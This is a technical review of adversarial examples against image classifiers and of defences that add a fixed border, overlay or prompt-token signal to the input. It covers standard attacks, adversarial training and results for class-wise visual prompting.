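# Defending image classifiers against adversarial examples by adding a fixed signal to the input

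## Adversarial examples, attackers and injected signals

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Most defences either train the network on attacked pictures or try to clean the picture before classification. In a smaller group of methods, the defender adds a pattern, called the injected signal, to the incoming picture, which may already contain an attack. The signal can be a coloured frame, a faint overlay, or a few extra vectors inside the network. In most versions, the defender computes one signal in advance and uses it for every picture.

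### The definition and the budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Suppose the classifier f correctly assigns an image x to class y. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if f scores a class other than y highest for z, the distance between x and z is at most the perturbation budget ε, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

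Distance here usually means the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a cap on the change to each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. Digital images commonly store 256 levels per colour, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to eight levels. Some work uses the Euclidean distance (L2) or a count of altered pixels (L0), and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly. A robustness figure means little without its budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can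 cope with that.

Inside the L-infinity ball, the worst perturbation δ is the one that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1],

where L is a loss function that grows as the classifier does worse. The standard choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a deep network this problem has many local maxima, and the practical attacks below only approximate the solution. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, is therefore an upper bound. A better attack can lower it.

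*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to show why changes this small matter. Suppose one unit of the network computes w·x over n pixel values. If the attacker shifts each value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with n. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an ε of 8/255 moves the sum by about 96m. At 224 × 224 pixels, the same ε moves it by about 4,700m. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions tend to cancel.

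The best-known demonstration, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. It set ε to 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image in that network's encoding. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the network labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%.

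### The attacks that measure robustness

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. The attacker computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst perturbation within the limit ε for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, so one long step can overshoot.

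Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones. The attacker starts at x or at a random point within the budget and then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value that has strayed outside the allowed range back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues ran the method from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the loss values there were nearly equal. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

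That conjecture assumes a loss with usable gradients, and cross-entropy sometimes fails to provide them. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the logits, the raw scores Z before the network converts them into probabilities. To push an image towards a target class t, their attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), with

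g = max( (largest Zᵢ among classes other than t) − Zₜ , −κ ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second decreases until class t leads every other class by the margin κ, and a search finds a suitable weight c. Carlini and Wagner's attack became known for succeeding on 100% of images against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Results tables use "CW" both for this attack and for PGD run on the same kind of margin loss, so two columns with that label may report different attacks.

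Each of these methods leaves choices to the person who runs it, and a careless or hopeful choice makes a defence look strong. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the choices. It is a fixed set of four attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy, a form of PGD that begins with steps of 2ε and halves them, restarting from the best point so far, whenever progress stalls;
- APGD on a margin loss that does not change when someone rescales the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
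- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy against APGD on cross-entropy but 40.22% against all four attacks. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients mislead the attacker.

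Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the classifier's output scores. The attacker first adds one-pixel-wide vertical stripes with values of +ε or −ε. At each later step, they pick a square at a random position, set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and query the classifier again. They keep the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead and discard it otherwise. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image. This crude procedure sometimes beats the gradient methods by a wide margin. On one defence in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while FAB did not fool the classifier on any additional image.

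RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack accuracy for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein, who created this set of attacks, recommend it as a minimum test. None of its attacks is designed for a particular defence, which matters for defences with unusual parts.

### Adversarial training

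Goodfellow and colleagues already trained networks on a mixture of clean and FGSM-attacked images, and cut the error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network that they trained on random noise of the same size still got at least 86% of attacked digits wrong. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

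The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats with fresh attacks. Danskin's theorem justifies this weight update if the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the training loss still falls steadily.

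The inner attack has to be strong. With a large perturbation budget, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Strong inner attacks are slow, because seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to every weight update. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images that no one has attacked. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Injected signals are appealing partly because they might recover some of this lost accuracy.

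### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold from the attacker only the random choices that a defence makes at test time, and the attacker still knows their distribution. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need white-box access to compute gradients.

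A transfer attacker, who has no access to the target's weights, trains or downloads a substitute network, computes adversarial examples on it, and sends them to the target. These examples often fool the target too, because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. A query-based attacker can submit images to the target and see its outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the score of every class, which Square Attack requires, from those who receive only the final decision, whose task is harder.

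The gap between these attackers can be very large. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, with adversarial examples from three sources. In all three cases, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most eight levels.

| Attack | Computed on the network itself | Computed on a separately trained copy | Computed on a copy without adversarial training |
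|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | – |

The accuracies in the last column are close to clean accuracy, so anyone who tested only with adversarial examples from the ordinary copy would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, also consider a gray-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and weights but does not know about the defence. This case is especially important for injected signals because the network may well be a public model, while the signal is small and separate from it, so an evaluator can easily leave the signal out of the attack.

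### Three ways to inject a signal

The injection operator B(x, b) combines an image x with a signal b, and the classifier receives the result in place of x.

In the border form, B places the image in the middle of a larger canvas and fills the surrounding strip with b. Lee, Yu and Ro (2023), in *Advancing Adversarial Training by Injecting Booster Signal*, use a strip 5 pixels wide on all four sides for CIFAR-10. This turns a 32 × 32 image into a 42 × 42 one, in which the signal fills 740 of 1,764 pixels. They argue that placing the signal outside the image leaves the original content unchanged and lets the defender make the signal as strong as they like, whereas a strong pattern on top of the image would hide what the classifier has to recognise.

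An overlay carries that risk but keeps the image at its original size. The simplest version, B(x, b) = clip(x + b), adds the signal b to the image x and clips each value to the range from 0 to 1. Another version replaces the pixels in a chosen region with the signal. A visual prompt is an overlay or border that the defender learns in order to steer a classifier whose weights stay fixed.

The token form of the signal is used in vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and pass information between tokens over many layers. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens. The defender adds a few learned vectors, called prompt tokens, to these. The prompt tokens cover no part of the image and need not correspond to any possible pixel values.

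All three forms differ from defences that try to delete the perturbation along with some fine detail, such as the JPEG compression, coarser pixel values and patch-by-patch reconstruction that Guo and colleagues tested. A border or a prompt token deletes nothing, and an overlay deletes very little, so the perturbation still reaches the network and the signal has to change how the network responds to it.

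The order of the steps determines which pixels the attacker controls. The attacker chooses δ and submits x + δ, the defender then adds the signal, and the classifier receives B(x + δ, b). The attacker may know b but cannot edit it. In their formulas, Lee and colleagues instead add the perturbation to the finished image, B(x, b) + p. Read literally, this lets the attacker alter the border too, which a real attacker could not do, so an equally well-run attack of that kind would if anything make the defence look weaker than it is. However, their algorithm passes the attacked images through B again, and it is unclear from the notation which version they ran. With an additive overlay, the order makes no difference apart from clipping.

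Once the defender has fixed b, the composed classifier f(B(x, b)) is a function of x alone. It has its own input gradient and its own adversarial examples, and every attack above applies to it without modification. The white-box attacker's problem becomes

maximise L(f(B(x + δ, b)), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A signal-unaware attack maximises L(f(x + δ), y), which omits the injected signal. Its examples succeed only if they transfer from f to the composed classifier, which is a different function because of the signal and sometimes further training. An adaptive attack targets the whole defence, including the signal.

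## What a fixed signal changes inside a classifier

A fixed signal carries no information about the image it is combined with, so it can affect the composed classifier f(B(x, b)) only by changing how the network processes images in general. The possible changes depend on the layer where the signal and image are first combined.

### The signal as a bias

In a fully connected layer, every unit computes a weighted sum of all its inputs and adds a constant, its bias. Stack the image x and the signal b into one long vector, and split the weight matrix W into the columns Wₓ that multiply the image and the columns W_b that multiply the signal. With c for the original biases,

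W[x; b] + c = Wₓx + (W_b b + c).

The signal changes only the bias and leaves the weights on the image as they were. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, point out that a signal can therefore push a purely linear model towards one class for all images, but cannot change how the model's scores depend on the image.

In a network with nonlinear units, the signal can also change the gradient of the score with respect to the input. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has the score v·ReLU(Wₓx + W_b b + c). Its input gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the units that are switched on, where wᵢ is the row of Wₓ that belongs to unit i. The signal shifts the biases, which switches units on or off and so changes which of the existing weights act on a given image,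 but it cannot add new weights.

The effect on robustness already appears in a classifier with one pixel x, one signal value b and one unit,

h = ReLU(4x + 2b − 1),

which answers "positive" when h exceeds 1. Its threshold is at x = 0.5 − 0.5b. Suppose the pixel value 0.6 should count as positive and 0.2 as negative.

| Signal b | Threshold | Margin of the positive | Margin of the negative |
|---|---|---|---|
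| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | misclassified |

With b = 0.2, the smallest margin doubles, but there is a limit to how much a signal can increase it. As long as the classifier gets both pixels right, the two margins add up to 0.4, the distance between the pixels, so the best a signal can do is split that distance evenly. If the threshold had been at 0.4 from the start, any signal would have reduced the smallest margin.

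An attacker who does not know about the signal b, looking for a small change that works, moves the pixel from 0.6 to 0.48, just past the old threshold. The attack fails because the threshold is now 0.4. An adaptive attacker, who knows b, has to move the pixel by about 0.2, which a budget of 0.25 allows. Testing with only the first attack would therefore make the classifier look robust when it is not.

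### Convolutions and borders

A convolution applies the same small filter K at every position of an image x and adds a single bias c. Because the filtering is linear, adding an overlay b gives K∗(x + b) + c = K∗x + (K∗b + c). The term K∗b is fixed but varies by position, so the overlay turns the filter's single bias into one that varies across the image. Clipping breaks the equality wherever x + b leaves the valid range.

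A signal placed in a border takes more layers to affect the whole image. With 3 × 3 filters, the first layer mixes border and image only in the outermost ring of image positions, and each further layer carries the signal one pixel inwards. The signal reaches the middle of a 32 × 32 image after 16 such layers, or fewer if the network shrinks its feature maps. By then it has passed through many nonlinear units together with parts of the image, so "a change of bias" no longer describes its effect well.

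### An extra token in an attention layer

In an attention layer, each token i compares its query vector qᵢ with the key vector kⱼ of every token j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ of the value vectors. Now the defender adds one prompt token with key k_s and value v_s. It takes a share of the attention,

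aᵢ = exp(qᵢ·k_s) / ( exp(qᵢ·k_s) + Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) ),

leaving out a scaling constant, and the output becomes

(1 − aᵢ) tᵢ + aᵢ v_s.

When the prompt token takes a share aᵢ of image token i's attention, the image token's new output is 1 − aᵢ times its old output plus aᵢ times a fixed vector. For example, if a token splits its attention among three others as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prompt token then takes a share of 0.2, the weights become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, in the same ratios as before. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes that a prompt cannot change the relative attention pattern over the content and can only bias the layer's output.

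A small change in the image moves the new output by roughly (1 − aᵢ)Δtᵢ + (v_s − tᵢ)Δaᵢ. The first term is smaller than Δtᵢ, the change without the prompt token, so the token damps the perturbation. However, aᵢ depends on the query and the keys, which the attacker can influence, and the second term grows with the distance between the fixed vector v_s and the old output tᵢ. An extra token can therefore make a layer either more or less sensitive to an attack.

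With n prompt tokens, the added vector can point anywhere in a space of up to n dimensions. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prompts use little of this space, because attention over the prompt positions stayed nearly constant across inputs. Their restriction applies only within a single layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that prompts at lower layers change the queries, keys and values of higher ones. Petrov and colleagues worked out the attention scores in the second of two consecutive attention layers. Each score is the sum of a constant, a term that depends only on the query token, a term that depends only on the key token, and a scaled-down copy of the original score. The attention pattern can therefore change, but none of the new terms depends on both tokens at once, and a change to the weights could add one that does.

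### Fixed signals that steer trained networks

The algebra might suggest that a fixed signal is a weak instrument. Experiments on large trained networks show otherwise.

Research on attacks first showed that one fixed pattern can change a classifier's predicted label for most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for such a pattern, v, with an algorithm that goes through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current v does not fool the network on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary, adds that to v, and shrinks the result back to the allowed size. The finished pattern altered each pixel by at most 10 of 255 levels and changed the label of 93.7% of 50,000 unseen photographs for the network VGG-F, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 78.9% for GoogLeNet. A pattern computed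 on VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of labels on each of the five other networks.

Most of the fooled images were given one of a few dominant labels, much as one would expect if the perturbation pushed them all in a fixed direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued to train VGG-F on images that carried universal perturbations, but a newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of images.

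Elsayed and colleagues went beyond causing mistakes and learned frames that made networks do a different job. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and froze the weights. In the simplest task, the networks counted the squares in a 36 × 36 picture placed in the middle of a 299 × 299 frame. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so "ostrich" meant ten squares. Other frames made the same networks classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column below shows results for the digit task on networks with random weights.

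| Network | Counting squares | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

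The frame only adds a bias to the first layer, and the nonlinear layers after it produce all other effects. Elsayed and colleagues found that the networks did about as well on digits with shuffled pixels, so resemblance between the old and new images doesn't explain the result. Training seems to matter, although one of the six untrained networks is a striking exception. They leave open whether the other five lack the capacity or are just harder to optimise.

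Both of these signals help an attacker. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) instead learned patches that help the classifier by minimising the loss that an adversarial patch maximises. They learned one patch per class for a frozen ResNet-50. For each training image, they pasted on the patch for its true class at a random position and angle, then adjusted the patch to lower the loss. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by 26.3%, presumably in relative terms, since a standard ResNet-50 starts at about 76%. On photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, it raised average accuracy by 31.7 percentage points, although neither the network nor the patches had been trained on those corruptions.

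These gains do not carry over to a defence that has to classify unknown pictures. Salman and colleagues choose the patch according to the true class. This works for a designer painting a landing pad for drones, who knows what the object is, but someone defending a classifier does not know the class, and a patch chosen this way would reveal it. The corruptions were also fixed in advance, so they were not adapted to the patch.

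### The limits of one shared signal

Petrov and colleagues tested how far small transformers can be steered when their weights are fixed, using sequences of digits. They trained a model with one attention layer to sort in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy, while a learned prefix, meaning extra vectors placed before the input of every attention layer, gave 0%. They trained another model on four tasks without indicating which one to perform, and a prefix selected the right task with 90% to 98% accuracy.

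A prefix could also steer a 40-layer model, trained on the same four tasks, to perform a new combination of them, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. On a task that required counting repeated digits, a prefix reached 1%. A small update to the weights of a 4-layer model reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix of 12 vectors, with the same number of learned values, got 0%. In these experiments, a fixed signal could select or combine abilities the network already had but could not add new ones.

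Researchers still disagree about how general that limit is. The first version of the paper called prompts "strictly less expressive" than retraining, but the revised version says "potentially less expressive". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change the measured attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. It argues that a fixed attention pattern is unlikely to explain the prefixes' poor results. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no prompt can make a fixed single-layer transformer memorise certain small data sets.

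By contrast, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function from a broad smooth class, given enough prompt tokens. Their network receives a single input token, so it has no attention pattern among content tokens to preserve. The construction pushes the prompt's share of the attention towards one, and the output becomes an average of prompt values weighted by their match with the input. The prompt acts as a stored table of examples, which may need to be very long. For a function with Hölder exponent 1 on data of ten intrinsic dimensions, the error bound shrinks with the sixth root of the number of tokens, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many tokens. A defence with a handful of prompt tokens is much closer to the case Petrov and colleagues describe.

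Sharing one signal among all images can make a classifier worse on some of them. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*, adapted frozen ImageNet networks to 11 other data sets by adding a learned pattern to every image. During training, the shared pattern raised the loss on many individual images even as the average fell. They then added a small network that produces a mask for each image, which sets how strongly the shared pattern appears at each place. Average accuracy with ResNet-18 rose from 46.85% to 52.53%. Replacing the shared pattern entirely with one generated per image lowered the average to 42.59%, so flexibility alone does not explain the gain. They also prove that the best loss attainable with per-image masks is no higher than with one fixed mask, though it may be equal, because the per-image masks can imitate the fixed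 one. All these accuracies were measured on clean images, not adversarial ones.

### Why stability asks for more than steering

To steer a network, the defender needs a single signal b that makes f(B(x, b)) the desired output for most images x. To make the network robust, the defender needs a b that makes f(B(x + δ, b)) the correct output for most x and every perturbation δ within the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, the output must then be correct at every point of a 3,072-dimensional cube, whereas steering involves only one point per image. The defender must also fix b before the attacker chooses δ.

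A shared signal is also at a disadvantage because it can't adapt to each image's gradient. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) cites a linear analysis in which reprogramming succeeds when the average input gradient is large, and this average grows when the gradients of different images point the same way. If gₓ is the input gradient at image x, then to first order an overlay of size ε can lower the average loss by at most ε times the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the *average* of the gₓ. An attacker who adapts a perturbation of the same size to each image raises the average loss by ε times the *average of the L1 norms*. The attacker's figure is never smaller, because gradients that point in different directions cancel in the first average but not in the second. A defender can compensate with a stronger signal, which is one reason to put it in a border.

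Making the signal stronger does not solve the other difficulty, which the one-pixel classifier already showed. If the signal only adds β to the score of class 1 relative to class 2, every image of class 1 gains β in margin and every image of class 2 loses β. Such a shift can still work for a universal perturbation, which only has to cause a wrong label. The patches of Salman and colleagues avoid the problem because they depend on the true class. A fixed defensive signal has to help images of all classes, so any benefit beyond correcting a badly placed boundary must come from using the nonlinear units to make the scores less sensitive to the pixels.

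Encouragingly, Elsayed and colleagues found that the frame worked as well on an adversarially trained Inception V3 network as on the ordinary one, with 97.52% accuracy on the digit task against 97.53%. Training a network to withstand small perturbations evidently does not stop it from responding to a large frame. However, accuracy on clean digits does not show whether the reprogrammed network was still robust on the digit task.

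### Does a smaller input gradient mean robustness?

Lee and colleagues explain their border signal by its effect on the input gradient. They argue that if the loss changes little with each pixel, a small perturbation should hardly change the prediction. This is right to first order, because the worst perturbation under an L-infinity budget ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. The same reasoning underlies the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues.

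The approximation becomes a guarantee if the gradient is small everywhere within the budget, not just at the clean image. Let G be the largest value of ‖g‖₁ over all permitted inputs. The loss can then rise by at most εG. The classifier can only be wrong if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. So if L + εG is below ln 2, no adversarial example exists. The gradient at x alone does not determine G. In the one-pixel classifier without a signal, the negative at 0.2 has h = 0 and a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack that starts there has no direction to follow, even though the classifier labels 0.51 as positive.

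A small Euclidean norm of the input gradient is weaker evidence of robustness to L-infinity attacks than it appears. The L1 norm is the relevant one for those attacks, and for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, it can be up to √3,072 ≈ 55 times as large.

Small gradients can still produce real robustness when training enforces them. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on clean ImageNet photographs with a penalty on ‖g‖₁. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the model kept 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. The penalty relies on smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 reached 30.00% with the smooth GELU function and 6.82% with ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

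The same work shows that small gradients do not guarantee robustness. On an ordinary ResNet-50, ten steps of PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, and the average gradient norm on those images was 0.030. The corresponding norm for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 11.78, almost 400 times as large. AutoAttack still reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.00%, although by the gradient argument the images with the tiny gradients should have been the safest.

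This pattern can arise when the loss saturates, a problem Carlini and Wagner avoided by attacking the raw scores. With two classes and a margin m between their scores, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is the gradient of m multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵐ). Multiplying all scores by ten leaves every decision and every adversarial example the same. But for an image with m = 2, it shrinks the size of the factor multiplying the gradient of the original m from 0.12 to about 0.00000002.

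Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found the effect in ordinary networks not designed as defences, where large weights alone inflated the margins. They corrected the attack by aiming it at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again and restores a usable gradient. On a small CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation size of 4/255, this correction lowered accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 28.66% to 9.93%, and under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.

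A defender who learns a signal by minimising cross-entropy can overestimate the gain in robustness by judging it from the gradient of the loss. Suppose the signal raises an image's margin m from 2 to 6 without changing the margin's slope. To first order, the attacker now needs a perturbation three times as large. The gradient of the loss, however, shrinks by a factor of 48, so using it to measure robustness overstates the improvement by a factor of 16. The ratio m/‖∇m‖₁, which estimates the L-infinity distance to the decision boundary, avoids this error because rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged. It is still a local estimate, so the defender has to check it by attacking the composed classifier.

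## Learning a signal for a classifier that stays frozen

A defender who has downloaded a trained network, or who lacks the resources for adversarial training, can keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust only the pixels of a signal. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) tried this with an ordinary ResNet-18 in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*. Without the signal, the network classifies 94.92% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none of them under PGD at 8/255, so any real robustness after the signal is added must come from the signal.

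### One prompt for every image

A visual prompt normally minimises the average loss on clean images. Chen and colleagues add a second term for attacked ones. With b for the prompt, the objective is

minimise over b: λ · average of L(f(x + b), y) + average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ + b), y) ].

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with the prompt in place of the weights, and the inner attack is ten steps of PGD. The constant λ balances the two terms, and Chen and colleagues set it to 1. Their prompt is an overlay on a strip 8 pixels wide at the edge of the image. If the strip runs along all four sides of a 32 × 32 image, it covers three quarters of the pixels and has 2,304 values to learn, compared with roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18.

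The universal prompt reached 27.75% clean accuracy and 16.9% robust accuracy against ten steps of PGD. A prompt trained on the clean term alone kept 94.48% clean accuracy but had no robustness. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label scores 10%, with or without an attack. The universal prompt beats that by about seven points under attack, but it lowers the network's clean accuracy by 67 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the limited capacity of a signal that is the same for every image.

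### One prompt for each class

Their remedy is to learn ten prompts, b₁ to b₁₀, one per class. In the simplest version, each prompt trains only on images of its own class, with the same two loss terms. The defender does not know the class of a new image, so the classifier needs a rule for choosing. It makes ten copies of the image, adds prompt i to copy i, reads from that copy only the score fᵢ for class i, and compares the ten scores:

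predicted class = the i that maximises fᵢ(x + bᵢ).

This version did worse than the single prompt, with 19.69% clean and 13.91% robust accuracy, because of how its prompts are trained. The prompt for "ship" is trained only on images of ships, so it can minimize its loss by making the network answer "ship" for every image. This also minimizes the adversarial term, because an attacker cannot change an output that does not depend on the image. Chen and colleagues found that the network gave nearly every test image the label of whichever prompt they added to it.

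They compare the mismatched prompt to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker has trained a network to associate with a chosen label. Here nobody has tampered with the network, and the prompt exploits an existing sensitivity, much as a universal perturbation does. The scores then give the selection rule little information for choosing the right class. A picture of a cat might score 0.98 for "cat" under the cat prompt and 0.99 for "ship" under the ship prompt, so the classifier would output "ship".

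The full method, Class-wise Adversarial Visual Prompting (C-AVP), adds three penalties that tie the prompts together. For an image x of class y they are:

- ℓ₁ = max( largest fₖ(x + bₖ) over k ≠ y − f_y(x + b_y), −τ ), which is low when the selection rule picks the true class;
- ℓ₂ = max( fᵢ(x + bᵢ) − f_y(x + bᵢ), −τ ), averaged over the wrong prompts i, which is low when the true class still wins under somebody else's prompt;
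- ℓ₃ = max( largest f_y(x + bₖ) over k ≠ y − f_y(x + b_y), −τ ), which is low when the true class scores higher under its own prompt than under any other.

Each penalty stops affecting the prompts once the desired margin reaches τ = 0.1. Chen and colleagues add three times the sum of the penalties to the original objective. With all three penalties, clean accuracy rises to 57.57% and robust accuracy to 34.75%. They also trained the prompts with every other combination of penalties except the pair ℓ₂ and ℓ₃. The last column below is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under attack.

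| Prompts and penalties | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal prompt | 27.75% | 16.90% | 61% |
| Class-wise, no penalties | 19.69% | 13.91% | 71% |
| ℓ₁ | 22.72% | 13.01% | 57% |
| ℓ₂ | 40.01% | 25.40% | 63% |
| ℓ₃ | 17.44% | 11.78% | 68% |
| ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | 57.03% | 32.39% | 57% |
| ℓ₁ and ℓ₃ | 26.02% | 15.80% | 61% |
| ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ | 57.57% | 34.75% | 60% |

The penalty aimed at the backdoor effect, ℓ₂, provides most of the benefit. ℓ₃ is slightly harmful alone and adds little to the other two, so Chen and colleagues suggest leaving it out where training compute matters.

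C-AVP has twice the robust accuracy of the universal prompt, but it also has twice the clean accuracy, so about the same share of correctly classified images survives attack. The penalties therefore seem to help C-AVP choose the right prompt more often, rather than resist attacks better. This fits the formulas, since all three penalties, as written, use clean images. Only the original objective includes attacked images, and there the perturbation passes through the prompt of the true class, never through the selection rule.

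Chen and colleagues measured C-AVP's inference time at 1.4 times that of the network alone, compared with 59 and 176 times for two test-time defences with higher robust accuracy. However, the number of copies grows with the number of classes, so a thousand-class problem would need a thousand forward passes per image.

### What the attacks were aimed at

Chen and colleagues tested C-AVP only against PGD, with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell from 34.75% to 33.63%, so more steps of the same attack would probably change little. C-AVP could still be masking gradients, which a different loss or a gradient-free attack might expose.

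A more serious uncertainty is which function PGD attacked. Chen and colleagues define robust accuracy as the accuracy, with the prompt added, on adversarial examples "against the victim model θ", where θ is the frozen network. PGD may have attacked the network alone, or the network with the prompt added, as in the training objective. Chen and colleagues do not specify which, or whether the test attack took the selection rule into account.

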